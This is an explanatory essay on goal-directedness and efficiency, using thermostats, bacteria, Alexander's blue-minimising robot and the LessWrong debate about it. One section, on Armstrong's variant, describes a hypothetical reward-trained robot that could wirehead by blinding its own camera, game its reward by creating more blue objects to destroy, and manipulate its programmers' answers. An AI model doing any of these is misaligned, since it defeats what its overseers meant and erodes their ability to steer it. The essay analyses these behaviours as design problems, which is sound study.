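# Must a Goal-Directed System Pursue Its Goal Efficiently? Thermostats, Bacteria and the Blue-Minimising Robot

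## What do "goal", "goal-directed" and "efficient" mean?

Behaviour is goal-directed when it aims at some end. A cat stalking a mouse behaves this way, unlike a stone rolling downhill. Biologists, engineers and philosophers have long spoken of goals in animals, single cells and machines as well as in people, but they still disagree about what justifies this. Part of the disagreement is about how slow, wasteful or unsuccessful a system can be and still have a goal.

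We say that a thermostat "tries" to keep a room at 20 °C, even if it lets the temperature drift between 17 and 23 °C. Many of us would hesitate to say that it literally tries to do anything, but we would hesitate just as much over an excellent thermostat. Our doubt seems to be about whether such a device can have a goal, and has little to do with how well it works.

Three systems make useful test cases. A thermostat is a temperature-sensitive switch that turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, with random changes of direction in between. It tends to delay the next change when food is becoming more plentiful, so on the whole it drifts toward areas with more food. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), Scott Alexander's essay for the online forum LessWrong, describes an imaginary robot that rolls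 forward, sweeps a camera about and fires a laser at whatever registers as blue. Alexander denied that the robot had the goal of minimising blue, and in the discussion of his essay someone claimed that a system can have a goal without pursuing it efficiently.

Whether that claim is true depends a good deal on what its terms mean.

### The basic terms

A goal is a state, or a range of states, toward which a system's behaviour is directed. Someone who wants the washing-up done before the guests arrive has a goal, and many different arrangements of clean plates would satisfy it. LessWrong's reference entry *Goal-Directedness* defines a goal as a world-state that an agent tries to achieve, which puts the doubtful word "tries" into the definition. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) instead describes a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a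 definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. That fits a torpedo and a ship better than it fits a thermostat, because keeping a room warm has no final moment. It is therefore better to count states that a system maintains as goals, as well as states that it reaches.

The phrase "directed toward" is hard to define. Matthew Tugby, a philosopher at Durham University, has examined the theory that goal-directedness consists in how a system is disposed to behave, including how it would behave in different circumstances. He finds it difficult to state a theory of this kind that avoids counterexamples, circularity and triviality together. There is no agreed analysis, and the definition above doesn't specify what a system needs to qualify. It also doesn't mention efficiency, so whether goals require it remains an open question.

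A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. "Take an umbrella whenever the forecast makes rain more likely than not" is a policy. Anything that acts has a policy, including the robot, because a policy describes what a system does without explaining why. The LessWrong entry distinguishes agents that represent a desired state internally and plan how to reach it from agents that merely follow a policy that leads to a certain state of the world. It calls the second case implicit goal-directedness.

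A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a commuter gives 10 to arriving at work on time and dry, 8 to arriving on time but wet, and 0 to arriving late. The bus keeps her dry but is on time only seven days in ten, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Cycling this morning would certainly get her there on time but wet, so its expected utility is 8. If she maximises expected utility, she cycles. A goal can be much cruder. "Be on time" only divides outcomes into those that achieve it and those that don't, without specifying how wet she should be willing to get to arrive on time.

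In negative feedback, a measured departure from a target causes action that reduces the departure. For example, a person under a shower that is too hot turns the tap toward cold, feels the result and turns it again. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this as control by the margin of error between where an object stands and its goal. They thought all purposeful behaviour could be considered to need some signal from the goal at some time, but the signal need not be continuous. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the strike once it has begun.

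### A system's goal and its designer's goal

The goals of a machine's maker or user are easily mistaken for the machine's own. Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that a clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's movement is not directed toward any final condition. Someone may use a gun for a definite purpose, but attaining a goal is not part of how the gun works, since its owner can also fire it at random. They called a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful because signals from the target steer it.

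Alexander put his robot in the same category as the clock and the gun. He suggested that the Department of Homeland Security might have built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. In that case, reducing the amount of blue was the department's goal, and *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* calls ascribing it to the robot "a confusion of levels". One can accept this distinction between a builder's goal and a machine's goal and still doubt his verdict on the robot.

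A machine that has a goal of its own doesn't necessarily share its maker's goal. Imagine a thermostat in a draughty hall. The householder wants comfortable bedrooms, but the thermostat regulates the temperature of the air around its sensor, and it may hold that air very close to 20 °C while the bedrooms overheat. It then performs badly by the householder's standard even though it regulates the hall air well. A complaint that a system is inefficient may therefore be a complaint that it has the wrong goal, or none.

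The thermostat's goal is also unclear. It could be a room at 20 °C, air at 20 °C next to the sensor, or just a certain position of the part that works the switch. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that attempts to detect goals from behaviour or from internal mechanism cannot distinguish a system directed toward one goal from a system directed toward a more finely specified one, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If that is right, there may be no fact about which goal the thermostat really has. But once someone has chosen a goal to discuss, we can still objectively measure how fast the system approaches it and how much energy it uses.

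### Getting there, and getting there efficiently

"Doing badly" can mean at least two things. In their 2021 review of the literature on goal-directedness, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman separated ideal accomplishment from efficiency, and found that writers relate these two to goal-directedness in different ways. Ideal accomplishment is how far a system can get in achieving its goal, however long it takes. Efficiency is how quickly the system moves toward the goal and how few resources it uses, compared with a stated standard.

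Consider two chess players. The first always wins, but takes a hundred moves over games that she could have finished in forty. Her ideal accomplishment is as high as it can be and her efficiency is low. The second plays briskly. By the fifteenth move he generally has an attack and an extra piece, and then he cannot finish, and loses. He covers most of the distance to a win at good speed and never arrives. (Briskness alone would not make him efficient. A player who gives his pieces away at great speed is not moving toward a win at all.)

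Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) describes a kind of program that is a more extreme version of the first player. It always eventually settles on the choice that was right when it began to deliberate. A chess program of this kind will find the right move, but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that is closer to the second player. It follows a moving light but overshoots each time it corrects its course, and the corrections grow until it misses the light. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth. His hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills, but nobody would conclude from this that he did not want to drink.

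People who build robots have had to keep the two apart for practical reasons. A standard test puts a robot at some point in a building and has it travel to another. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines success in such tests as stopping within a set distance of the goal, typically three metres (a good example of a goal that is a range of states), and lists the length of the path as a separate quantity. It then gives a popular score that combines them, "success weighted by path length" or SPL. Each trial earns a mark, and SPL is the average of the marks. A failure earns 0, and a success earns

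$$\min\left(1, \frac{L}{D}\right)$$

where L is the length of the shortest path and D the distance that the robot travelled. The longer the detour, the less a success is worth. *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats an instructive illustration. A robot that reaches its goal in half the trials, always by the shortest path, scores 0.5. A robot that reaches its goal every time, by a path twice as long as necessary, also scores 0.5. The score may be convenient for ranking machines, but from the number alone nobody could tell a direct robot that often fails from a reliable one that wanders. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021), which proposed a rival score, ran into the same trouble when comparing the efficiency of six versions of a robot's controller, and the remedy was to recalculate the scores on only those trials, 87% of the total, in which all six had succeeded.

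### Efficient by what standard?

SPL compares the robot's path with the shortest possible path, which a robot that has never seen the building cannot know. Whether that comparison is fair depends on what we want to know, but calling something "efficient" is incomplete unless we say what we are comparing it with.

One standard of efficiency is what an agent with unlimited knowledge and computation would do. If it had to find its way through a building, it would know where every corridor leads and which doors are locked, and it would work out the best route before taking a step.

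A less demanding standard is that the system makes the best use of the information it has. This is close to what Russell and Subramanian call perfect rationality, which means acting at every instant to maximise expected utility, given the information acquired so far. They point out that this does not require omniscience. But thinking would have to take no time, and they conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist for any non-trivial environment.

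The remaining standard is the best use of the abilities the system has, including its ability to think. The economist Herbert Simon called for something similar in 1955. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with a conception of rationality suited to the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. Russell and Subramanian's version is bounded optimality, which an agent achieves if it behaves as well as possible given its computational resources. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares what a language model achieves with what it could have achieved by fully using its capabilities. An agent that is poor at judging the height of blocks, and so builds a tower lower than the best possible, can still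 get the top score on this measure.

An example shows how much the choice matters. A walker without a map set out for a railway station. The shortest route takes 10 minutes, and he took 14. He lost two of the extra minutes on a street that looked the most direct but was closed beyond a bend. He lost the other two on a street that curved back the way he had come. A flawless reasoner could have predicted that curve from the position of the sun and the turnings already taken. The walker saw the sun and remembered the turnings, but he has a poor sense of direction and can't combine such clues as he walks.

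| Standard | Time it allows | Allowed time ÷ time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited knowledge and computation | 10 minutes | 0.71 |
| Best use of the information he has | 12 minutes | 0.86 |
| Best use of the abilities he has | 14 minutes | 1.00 |

He was inefficient by the first standard, somewhat inefficient by the second, and as efficient as he could be by the third. Suppose a different walker takes the same route in the same 14 minutes, but she has an excellent sense of direction and is distracted. She could have done it in 12 minutes, so she falls short of the third standard even though her journey was the same as his. Applying this standard therefore requires knowing what a system is capable of, which we generally can't learn by watching it once.

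In the middle row, the best use of incomplete information also depends on whether one cares about the average case or the worst case. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1991), in *Shortest paths without a map*, studied the worst case for a searcher who knows where the goal is but discovers obstacles only on reaching them. They looked for the rule that gives the best guarantee on the distance travelled, compared with the shortest path. The natural rule of always going round the nearest corner can make the journey almost twice as long as the shortest path. If all the obstacles are squares of the same size, a refinement of that rule guarantees that over long distances the journey will be at most about 50% longer than the shortest path, and no rule can guarantee a lower figure. If the obstacles may be rectangles of any shape, no rule can guarantee any fixed ratio. In a town of equal square blocks,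 and at a steady pace, the best available guarantee on a 10-minute route would therefore be roughly 15 minutes, so our walker's 14 minutes is within it.

A standard of efficiency must also specify what it holds fixed. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* criticises SPL because the shortest path need not be the fastest. A robot that can steer while moving may arrive sooner on a wide curve than on a shorter path that makes it stop to turn, so its time should be compared with the fastest time its own dynamics allow. Even the all-knowing agent of the first standard must be assumed to have the walker's legs, because otherwise every pedestrian would count as inefficient for being slower than a helicopter.

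A system's abilities can be defined too narrowly. If we hold everything about a system fixed, including the rule by which it acts, it could not have acted differently. Every system would then make perfect use of its abilities, and the word "efficient" would be useless. Russell and Subramanian avoid this by fixing the machine and letting the program vary. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine could run. Granting for the moment that Alexander's robot has the goal of reducing blue, it is inefficient by this standard, because a better program could destroy far more blue with the same camera, laser and wheels.

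## If the blue-minimising robot wants to see no blue, why does it not shoot its own camera?

A robot that destroys fewer blue objects than it could is inefficient only if its goal is to reduce blue. Alexander thought his robot had no goal. His reasons begin with its program, which is short enough to give in full.

### The program, the hologram and the lens

The robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* it repeats four steps:

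1. It rolls forward a certain distance.
2. It sweeps the camera about and continuously averages the red, green and blue values of the pixels in the image.
3. If the blue value passes a threshold, it stops and fires the laser at the part of the world that matches the blue area of the image.
4. It continues on its way.

The robot never checks whether a shot worked, counts the remaining blue objects or works out where to find more. But in ordinary surroundings it destroys many blue objects, and anyone watching would probably say it was trying to rid the world of blue. A surgeon might use such a machine to burn away cancer cells dyed blue.

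Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey hologram projector, which casts the image of a blue object five metres in front of itself. The camera passes over the projector and detects no blue. When it reaches the image, the robot fires, and the beam goes straight through. The robot returns several times, with the same result. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue, but the robot doesn't shoot it because the projector itself isn't blue.

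Next he fits a lens that inverts colours. Pure blue has red, green and blue values of 0, 0 and 255 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Inversion subtracts each value from 255, which gives yellow (255, 255, 0). Blue things now look yellow to the camera and yellow things look blue, so the robot fires at yellow things instead of blue ones. It doesn't stop anyone from fitting the lens, unless the person is wearing blue and it fires at them. It also doesn't correct for the lens afterwards by firing at whatever looks yellow.

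One commenter noticed that, even without a lens, the robot might fire at white things too if it checks only the blue value, because white also has a blue value of 255. It is simplest to assume that the test picks out only blue.

Alexander also imagines giving the robot human-level intelligence in a side module, which can observe what the robot does but can't read its code. Even after the module learns exactly what a hologram projector is, the robot keeps firing at the image. With the lens in place, the module realises that it is shooting yellow objects, is perhaps ashamed of itself, and looks for advice. Quirinus Quirrell, a character from the Harry Potter books, tells it that robots really care about status and only pretend to care about blue. The economist Robin Hanson tells it that the robot contains two agents, one against blue and one against yellow, which might agree to take alternate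 days. Anna Salamon, who writes about practical rationality, tells it that robots are not automatically strategic and have to learn techniques for keeping to their goals.

In Salamon's explanation alone, the robot's goal is unchanged and the fault is in how the robot pursues it. Alexander thought all his advisers had part of the answer, but that the basic mistake was calling the machine a blue-minimising robot. He also didn't think a more careful description of the goal, such as one with an exception for holograms, would help. He compared that to overfitting, in which someone bends a curve through every data point and so records the data without explaining it. The robot finds something that looks blue and shoots it. He called it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning it runs fixed responses and doesn't choose them for their results.

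### The exchange in the comments

Alexander was then writing under the name Yvain, and LessWrong Wiki's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)* lists the essay as the first of sixteen posts. The first serious objection came from Richard Kennaway. IAPCT, an organisation devoted to perceptual control theory, links to his demonstration of a many-legged robot. According to that theory, organisms act to keep what they perceive close to certain values.

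Kennaway said that a robot can have a goal even though it runs a program, just as it can have one even though it consists of atoms. In his view, goals are the controlled variables of control systems, the quantities that such systems hold near a target, or set point. The robot's controlled variable is the number of blue objects, and its set point is zero. If there are any blue objects, the robot fires, which reduces their number. The Department of Homeland Security may also have had a goal when it built the robot, but that would be separate. Kennaway added that the robot does not have a further goal of being "the best destroyer of blue objects possible". If it met blue objects that no laser could damage, it would fail to control their number, and he thought that asking whether it was still a control system would be like asking whether a table with a broken leg was still a table.

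Alexander had a more demanding idea of a goal. He imagined another robot that really did have the goal of killing terrorists. It would do everything it could to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, since a robot making cars lets terrorists live. The blue-minimising robot would let anyone reprogram it. Alexander also found no variable for the number of blue objects in its program, only a stimulus, blue, and a response, firing.

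Kennaway answered that the robot is a control system because of its environment, in which shooting at blue objects destroys them. He said that a thermostat also looks like a mere stimulus-response device until one puts it back in the room it heats. His answer explains why the number of blue objects needn't appear in the program, but it also implies that the robot could lose its goal while its program stayed the same. Other commenters imagined a blue goo that absorbs laser light and grows, and blue aliens who thrive on laser light and would take the robot for an automatic baby feeder. Around these, the robot's shots would produce more blue, so it would no longer be controlling the number of blue objects, and by Kennaway's account it should lose its goal. He could reply that only the environment the robot was designed for counts, and he did speak of that environment. But then the robot's goal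 would depend on what its designers had in mind, although he had said that their goal and the robot's were separate.

P. J. Eby, another commenter, suspected Kennaway would say that the robot's goal was to minimise its *perception* of blue. Eby wasn't convinced. The robot was programmed to scan and shoot, not to notice when there was too much blue and get rid of it. He thought that, at most, it behaved as if it had such a goal.

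Kennaway had spoken of the number of blue objects rather than the robot's perception of blue, and Alexander's next argument depends on the difference. Alexander wrote that, by his definition of a goal, a robot that wanted to minimise its perception of blue would fire exactly once, at its own camera, and then sit still until someone turned it off. Without a working camera, it would see no blue. The argument does not apply to the goal Kennaway had described, because blinding the robot does not reduce the number of blue objects.

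Eby replied that human beings could also meet many of their goals more easily in this way, yet we still do the equivalent of shooting at blue things. More to the point, he said, "systems need not efficiently work towards their goals' fulfillment." He also repeated that goals are in the eye of the beholder, so he was not insisting that the robot really had one, only that its failure to shoot its camera didn't count against its having a goal.

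When Kennaway asked Alexander what definition he was using, Alexander said the important word was "reflective", as opposed to a reflex. If the robot can reflect that it ought to shoot the projector, but that thought doesn't lead it to shoot, he begins to doubt that a goal drives its behaviour.

### The premise that Eby rejects

Alexander's argument about the camera can be written out like this:

1. A system that has a goal takes the efficient means to that goal.
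2. The efficient means to seeing no blue is to shoot the camera, and the robot doesn't do that.
3. Therefore, the robot doesn't have the goal of seeing no blue.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise, and Eby rejects the first. Alexander didn't state that premise in general terms, but he needs something like it, because otherwise the fact that the robot doesn't shoot its own camera wouldn't prove his conclusion.

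The premise is too strong as it stands. It implies that a chess player who always wins, but takes a hundred moves when forty would do, doesn't have the goal of winning, and that someone who takes a wrong turning on the way to a station doesn't have the goal of getting there.

We could weaken the efficiency requirement by asking only that a system make the best use of the abilities it has, but then the second premise becomes doubtful. The camera and the laser share a turret, and the laser fires at what the camera sees, so the robot could not hit its own camera without a mirror. One commenter thought that a robot with a good enough model of the world would find one. But we could hardly expect a robot to manage the shot if it had no mirror available or did not know what a mirror does.

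Wei Dai, another commenter, described a robot that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. Outwardly it behaves just like Alexander's robot, but it chooses each shot for its expected result. If its grid has no place for a camera, it can't consider shooting one. It keeps firing at a hologram because its predictions never change, so it expects every shot to work. Its choices are efficient given its beliefs. Failing to shoot the camera is therefore what we would expect both from a system with a goal and a poor model of the world and from a system with no goal.

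A better premise would be that a system with a goal takes a much better means when it knows of one, can use it and has no reason not to. This is plausible but hard to apply to the robot. The basic model knows nothing about its camera. The intelligent model knows what a camera is, but the part that knows this does not control the laser. A commenter said that if the robot's program took over his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, he would conclude that he had lost control of it, not that he had begun to care about blue. His case resembles that of a patient whose leg kicks when a doctor taps his knee. The patient may know that the kick is useless and still kick, which is a good reason to call it a reflex, and we cannot infer from it what he wants.

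The words "no reason against it" matter for Eby's remark about human beings. Suppose a woman dreads seeing unpaid bills. She could avoid seeing them with almost no effort by never opening her post, but she opens it and pays. It is more natural to say that she wants not to owe money, which paying achieves quite efficiently, than that she is inefficiently pursuing the goal of seeing no bills. Even if all she cared about with bills was not seeing them, blinding herself would be a terrible idea, because she needs her eyes for nearly everything else she wants to do. Such examples don't show that people pursue their goals inefficiently. To show that, we would need cases in which someone does badly at what she herself is trying to do.

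Alexander also would not have been embarrassed to hear that people fail his test, since he told a commenter that the robot was a metaphor for people and titled a later post in his sequence *To what degree do we have goals?* The slow chess player is a better counterexample than Eby's, because hardly anyone doubts that she is trying to win.

So Eby was right to reject the first premise. Alexander therefore needs another argument to show that the robot has no goal, though his conclusion could still be true.

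### A room with ten blue objects

Whether the robot is efficient depends on the goal we assume. Suppose a closed room contains ten blue objects, each of which takes one shot to destroy, and nobody brings in any more. The robot can destroy all the objects with ten shots, or it can hit its own camera with one shot reflected off a mirror on the wall.

| Plan | Shots | Blue objects left | Blue objects the robot sees afterwards |
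|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at each object | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire at the camera | 1 | 10 | 0 |

If the goal is to see no blue, both plans achieve it. We can measure the efficiency of the plan that the robot actually follows by comparing the shots needed with the shots fired:

$$\frac{1}{10} = 0.1$$

If the goal is to have no blue objects in the room, shooting the camera achieves nothing. The robot needs at least ten shots to reach that goal, so the same ten shots have an efficiency of 10 ÷ 10 = 1. If someone brought in ten new blue objects every day, the robot would fire 300 shots over thirty days, whereas one shot at the camera would have kept it from ever seeing blue again.

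A robot that wanted to see no blue would not even need to shoot its camera. It could turn to face a bare wall and stay there.

The way Alexander's robot moves seems to be better evidence about its goal than its failure to shoot its own camera. It keeps rolling forward and sweeping its camera about, which is how it comes to see blue in the first place. One commenter asked why a robot that minimised the blue it detected would ever go looking for blue things. If it sees none now, searching can only make matters worse. The chess player's extra moves only delay her win, but this robot's movements between shots work directly against seeing no blue. They make sense if the goal is to reduce the number of blue objects in the world.

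The lens supports the opposite conclusion. If ten yellow objects are added to the room with the ten blue ones, and the robot is fitted with the colour-inverting lens, it fires ten shots and destroys the yellow objects. Nothing looks blue to it any more, but all ten blue objects remain. So the way the robot moves fits a goal about the world, the way it chooses targets under the lens fits a goal about perception, and neither goal fits everything it does.

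### Three candidate goals

A commenter proposed a third possibility, that the robot's goal is to fire when it sees blue, and pointed out that the robot would then achieve its goal. The table compares what the robot does in four situations with what a well-informed, efficient system would do if it had each of the three goals.

| Situation | What the robot does | Goal: less blue in the world | Goal: less blue seen | Goal: fire on seeing blue |
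|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologram | Fires through the image on every visit | Destroy the projector | Look away, blind the camera or destroy the projector | Fire at the image |
| Colour-inverting lens | Fires at yellow things | Remove the lens, or fire at what looks yellow | Look away, blind the camera or fire at yellow things | Fire at yellow things |
| Blue-tinted mirror that sends the beam back | Fires and damages itself | Keep out of the beam while other blue things remain | Fire, if the beam will hit the camera | Fire, unless future shots matter |
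| Someone reprogramming it to make cars | Nothing | Resist | Resist, unless it would then see less blue | Do nothing, unless future shots matter |

The robot never does what the first goal requires. Under the lens, it does one of the things that would serve the second goal, and at the mirror it may also do so by chance. The third goal matches the robot's behaviour in all four rows, as long as future shots don't matter.

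The mirror example comes from an argument among the commenters. One had suggested that, at best, the robot prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Another objected that a blue-tinted mirror would make the robot shoot itself, which would greatly reduce its ability to shoot in future. A defender of the suggestion replied that a destroyed robot doesn't see blue either, so the example is consistent with the preference. But if the robot knew that its camera was indestructible and its gun wasn't, it would still fire, and would end up looking at blue with no working gun. The defender then proposed that the robot prefers *trying* to shoot. But it would fire even if the returning beam was going to damage its program so that it never tried again, and the defender conceded that goals couldn't describe its behaviour.

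The mirror also undermines the argument about the camera. If the beam reflects into the lens, the robot accidentally shoots its own camera, which is what Alexander expected a machine that wanted to see no blue to do. Nobody would conclude from this that the robot wanted to see no blue. But if using the best means doesn't show that a system has a goal, it is hard to see why failing to use it once should show that the system lacks one.

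The third goal fits so well because, once we ignore future shots, it just restates the program. The commenter who proposed it accepted that if a bug made the robot miss a blue object every ten days, the misses would have to count as part of the goal. A robot with this kind of goal can't fail, so it can't be inefficient. The goal also doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the program.

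The table is unfair to the robot in one respect. Its last three columns describe well-informed and efficient systems, and Eby's point was that a system with a goal may be neither. A clumsy robot that wanted less blue in the world and did not know about projectors would also fire at the hologram, though it might eventually stop. One commenter distinguished a really dumb robot that minimises blue from a really smart robot that shoots at blue things. If a shot doesn't stop something from being blue, the dumb minimiser gives up on shooting it, while the smart shooter fires again because its shots were never a means to anything. This seems to me a fairer test than whether the robot shoots its own camera, since a system can pass it by dropping a means that isn't working, without finding the best means or even a good one. Alexander's robot fails this test because it fires at the hologram on every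 visit.

Wei Dai's robot also fails this test, since it never learns from a useless shot, even though it chooses every shot to reduce the number of blue cells. A thermostat fails too, because in a room with an open window it will keep the heating on all winter, however little good that does. Anyone who thinks that these systems have goals therefore can't use the hologram to show that the blue-minimising robot has none.

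### Armstrong's version

Stuart Armstrong's *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021) keeps the robot's behaviour but changes its history. Model splintering is Armstrong's name for what happens when the concepts used to state a goal stop picking out the same things in new situations, as "blue" and "looks blue" do under the lens. Armstrong supposes that the robot is a reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward, and that its trainers rewarded it for blasting blue objects. It would then seem that they had designed a utility-maximiser to minimise blue, but hadn't designed it very well. So the same shot at a hologram could be a fixed response in Alexander's robot and a mistake in Armstrong's.

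Whether the trained robot would shoot its own camera depends on its reward. If it gets one point for each blue object it destroys, then in the room with ten objects it can earn ten points by shooting them and none if it blinds itself first, so it has good reason to protect its camera. If it instead loses a point for each blue object it sees in each sweep, it can stop the losses by shooting its camera. A reward for destroying blue objects could also lead the robot to make more of them. If it made five more and then destroyed all fifteen, it would earn fifteen points instead of ten, although the room would end up no better than if it had destroyed only the original ten. A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* had imagined a smart robot filling the universe with blue things to shoot. "Destroy blue objects" and "have less blue" are therefore different goals, even though a robot in an ordinary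 room would fire the same shots for either.

In Armstrong's story, the robot improves its own reward, so its designers don't have to choose a perfect one. It begins as a surgical robot rewarded for destroying cells of a certain blue. After a while it notices that most of these cells share other features, such as their extent and the way they change, which are the features of cancer. The match with blue is imperfect, because some healthy cells are blue, some cancerous ones are not, and some of the dye floats freely. The reward also drops if the robot blasts too hard. The robot infers that its reward may be a rough approximation to destroying cancer cells. Until it knows, it acts cautiously with respect to all the goals it might have, and it asks its programmers which one they meant as soon as it can.

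Later the robot finds that the programmers' answers are biased, and that it could manipulate them. It starts to check its goal against idealised versions of the programmers, and takes into account that a surgical team designed it. Once it can predict everything that people will tell it, their answers give it no more information, and it remains somewhat cautious for good.

If the robot shot its own camera, that would be an example of what Armstrong calls wireheading, in which a system gets a good signal without bringing about what the signal stands for. Alexander thought a robot with a real goal would shoot its camera. Armstrong designs his robot to avoid this, because its goal is supposed to concern the patient and not the signal. The robot needs an explicit guard against wireheading, so it treats a possible goal as less likely to be the true one if that goal is suspiciously easy to satisfy.

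Armstrong says that a reinforcement learner would not develop in this way by itself, and that someone would have to design the behaviour in. He thinks this is possible because human beings can already do these things, at least imperfectly. The post is a sketch without an experiment, and it can't settle whether Alexander's robot has a goal, because Armstrong has replaced that robot with another. But it does show that Alexander's robot has no way of discovering that blue is only a rough guide to what it should destroy, so when it fires at yellow things, only the people watching can tell that anything has gone wrong. Armstrong's robot can discover this, and would therefore treat the lens as a problem to solve.

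## Why can a thermostat be said to have a goal?

The case for saying that a device as simple as a thermostat has a goal depends largely on feedback, in which the result of one action affects the next. The heater warms the air, the air warms the sensor, and the warmer sensor turns the heater down or off. Alexander's robot, by contrast, keeps firing at a hologram because the result of one shot has no effect on the next.

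### The feedback loop

The sensor measures the temperature of the air around it, and the dial sets the set point, for example 20 °C. The error is the difference between the two, so a reading of 17 °C gives an error of 3 °C. The error controls the heater, and the heat reduces the error. Everything else that warms or cools the room is a disturbance, such as a frosty night, an open window or a dozen guests. The thermostat doesn't have to identify any of these. It responds in the same way to a frosty night and an open window because both lower the reading.

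The simplest thermostats are switches. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. Set to 20 °C, it lets the room vary between about 19 and 21 °C. Other controllers vary the heat with the size of the error, so a very cold room gets more heat than a slightly cool one.

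People built such loops long before central heating. Ktesibios, an inventor in ancient Alexandria, made a water clock that needed a steady flow, but water runs faster from a full vessel than from a nearly empty one. According to *The Things We Do*, a book about purposeful behaviour, he kept the water level in the vessel constant, much as a modern toilet refills its tank. The water level is the controlled variable in the toilet, and every flush is a disturbance.

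### On the bench and on the wall

In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Kennaway imagined taking a thermostat out of its surroundings and putting it on a workbench. Someone with a hairdryer and some ice can bring the sensor to any temperature and watch the switch open and close. The thermostat is then purely responding to a stimulus, and it doesn't hold anything steady because the switch has no effect on the sensor's temperature.

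Once the thermostat is back on the wall, the experimenter can't set the sensor's temperature as easily. In Kennaway's example, someone puts a candle near the thermostat. The sensor warms up, the heater cuts out, and the rest of the room cools until the sensor is back near its usual temperature. A visitor who didn't know about the thermostat would see someone light a candle and the room get colder. A strong enough flame would overwhelm the system, but Kennaway thought we would learn nothing from this about how it normally works.

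If a thermostat has a goal because it controls temperature, it has that goal only as part of a working control loop, just as the robot would have a goal only in the right surroundings.

### A room that never reaches 20 °C

A loop can work and still never reach its set point. Suppose a room loses 100 watts for every degree that it is warmer than the air outside, and its heater gives 400 watts for every degree that the room is below 20 °C. The temperature settles where the heat coming in equals the heat going out. If T is the temperature of the room and O is the temperature outside, that means

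$$400(20 - T) = 100(T - O)$$

which gives

$$T = 16 + \frac{O}{5}$$

When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 16 °C. At that temperature, the heater supplies 400 × 4 = 1,600 watts and the room loses 100 × 16 = 1,600 watts. The table compares this system with a heater that supplies a constant 1,600 watts whatever the temperature.

| Outside | Room with the thermostat | Heat from the thermostat's heater | Room with a constant 1,600 watts |
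|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 20 °C | 0 watts | 36 °C |
| 10 °C | 18 °C | 800 watts | 26 °C |
| 0 °C | 16 °C | 1,600 watts | 16 °C |
| −10 °C | 14 °C | 2,400 watts | 6 °C |

When it is 0 °C outside, both rooms are at 16 °C. Both would return to that temperature after someone briefly opened the door, though the room with the thermostat would recover five times as fast. But if the temperature outside drops to −10 °C, the room with the thermostat cools by 2 °C and the other by 10 °C.

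The thermostat can't hold the room at 20 °C when it is colder outside, because at 20 °C the error is zero and the heater produces no heat. A more responsive heater would bring the room closer to 20 °C but still fall short. If it produced 1,900 watts per degree of error instead of 400, the room would settle at 19 °C on a freezing day.

The fault lies in the rule that controls the heater, not in the heater's power. Holding the room at 20 °C on a freezing day would take only 2,000 watts, and the heater would give 8,000 if the room were at 0 °C. The standard engineering remedy is to keep increasing the heat until the room reaches 20 °C, which the same heater could do. Under its present rule it stays 4 °C short however long it runs, so its ideal accomplishment is limited and it does not make the best use of its own equipment.

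A set point of 20 °C accounts for every row of the table, including the one in which the heater does nothing. If we said instead that the system's goal was 16 °C all along, so that it counted as successful, we would also have to say that its goal was 14 °C in colder weather and 18 °C in milder weather. If the goal is whatever temperature the room reaches, the system can never fail, and neither can the constant heater.

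### How to find out what a system controls

William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, proposed a test for what a system controls. The tester guesses a quantity that the system might be controlling, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if the system did nothing, then applies the disturbance and measures the change. If the quantity moves about as far as predicted, the guess was probably wrong. If it moves much less, the tester finds out what opposed the change and checks that the system can sense the quantity. Blocking the sensing should stop the opposition.

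In the example, the drop to −10 °C would have cooled the room by 10 °C if the heater had stayed at 1,600 watts. The room cooled by only 2 °C, so the system prevented four-fifths of the change. Kennaway's candle shows that it isn't quite right to say the system controls the room's temperature, although this result suggests that it does.

Suppose it is 0 °C outside, and a candle keeps the air at the sensor 3 °C warmer than the rest of the room but adds negligible heat to the room as a whole. If the heater didn't respond, the room would stay at 16 °C and the sensor would rise from 16 to 19 °C. But the heater responds as if the set point for the room were 17 °C. The balance becomes 400 × (17 − T) = 100 × T, so the room settles at 13.6 °C and the sensor at 16.6 °C.

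The sensor has warmed by only 0.6 °C instead of 3 °C, so the system is opposing the change there. The candle alone would not have changed the room's temperature, but the heating system has caused the room to cool by 2.4 °C. So the system controls the temperature at the sensor, and controls the temperature of the room only because the two normally rise and fall together.

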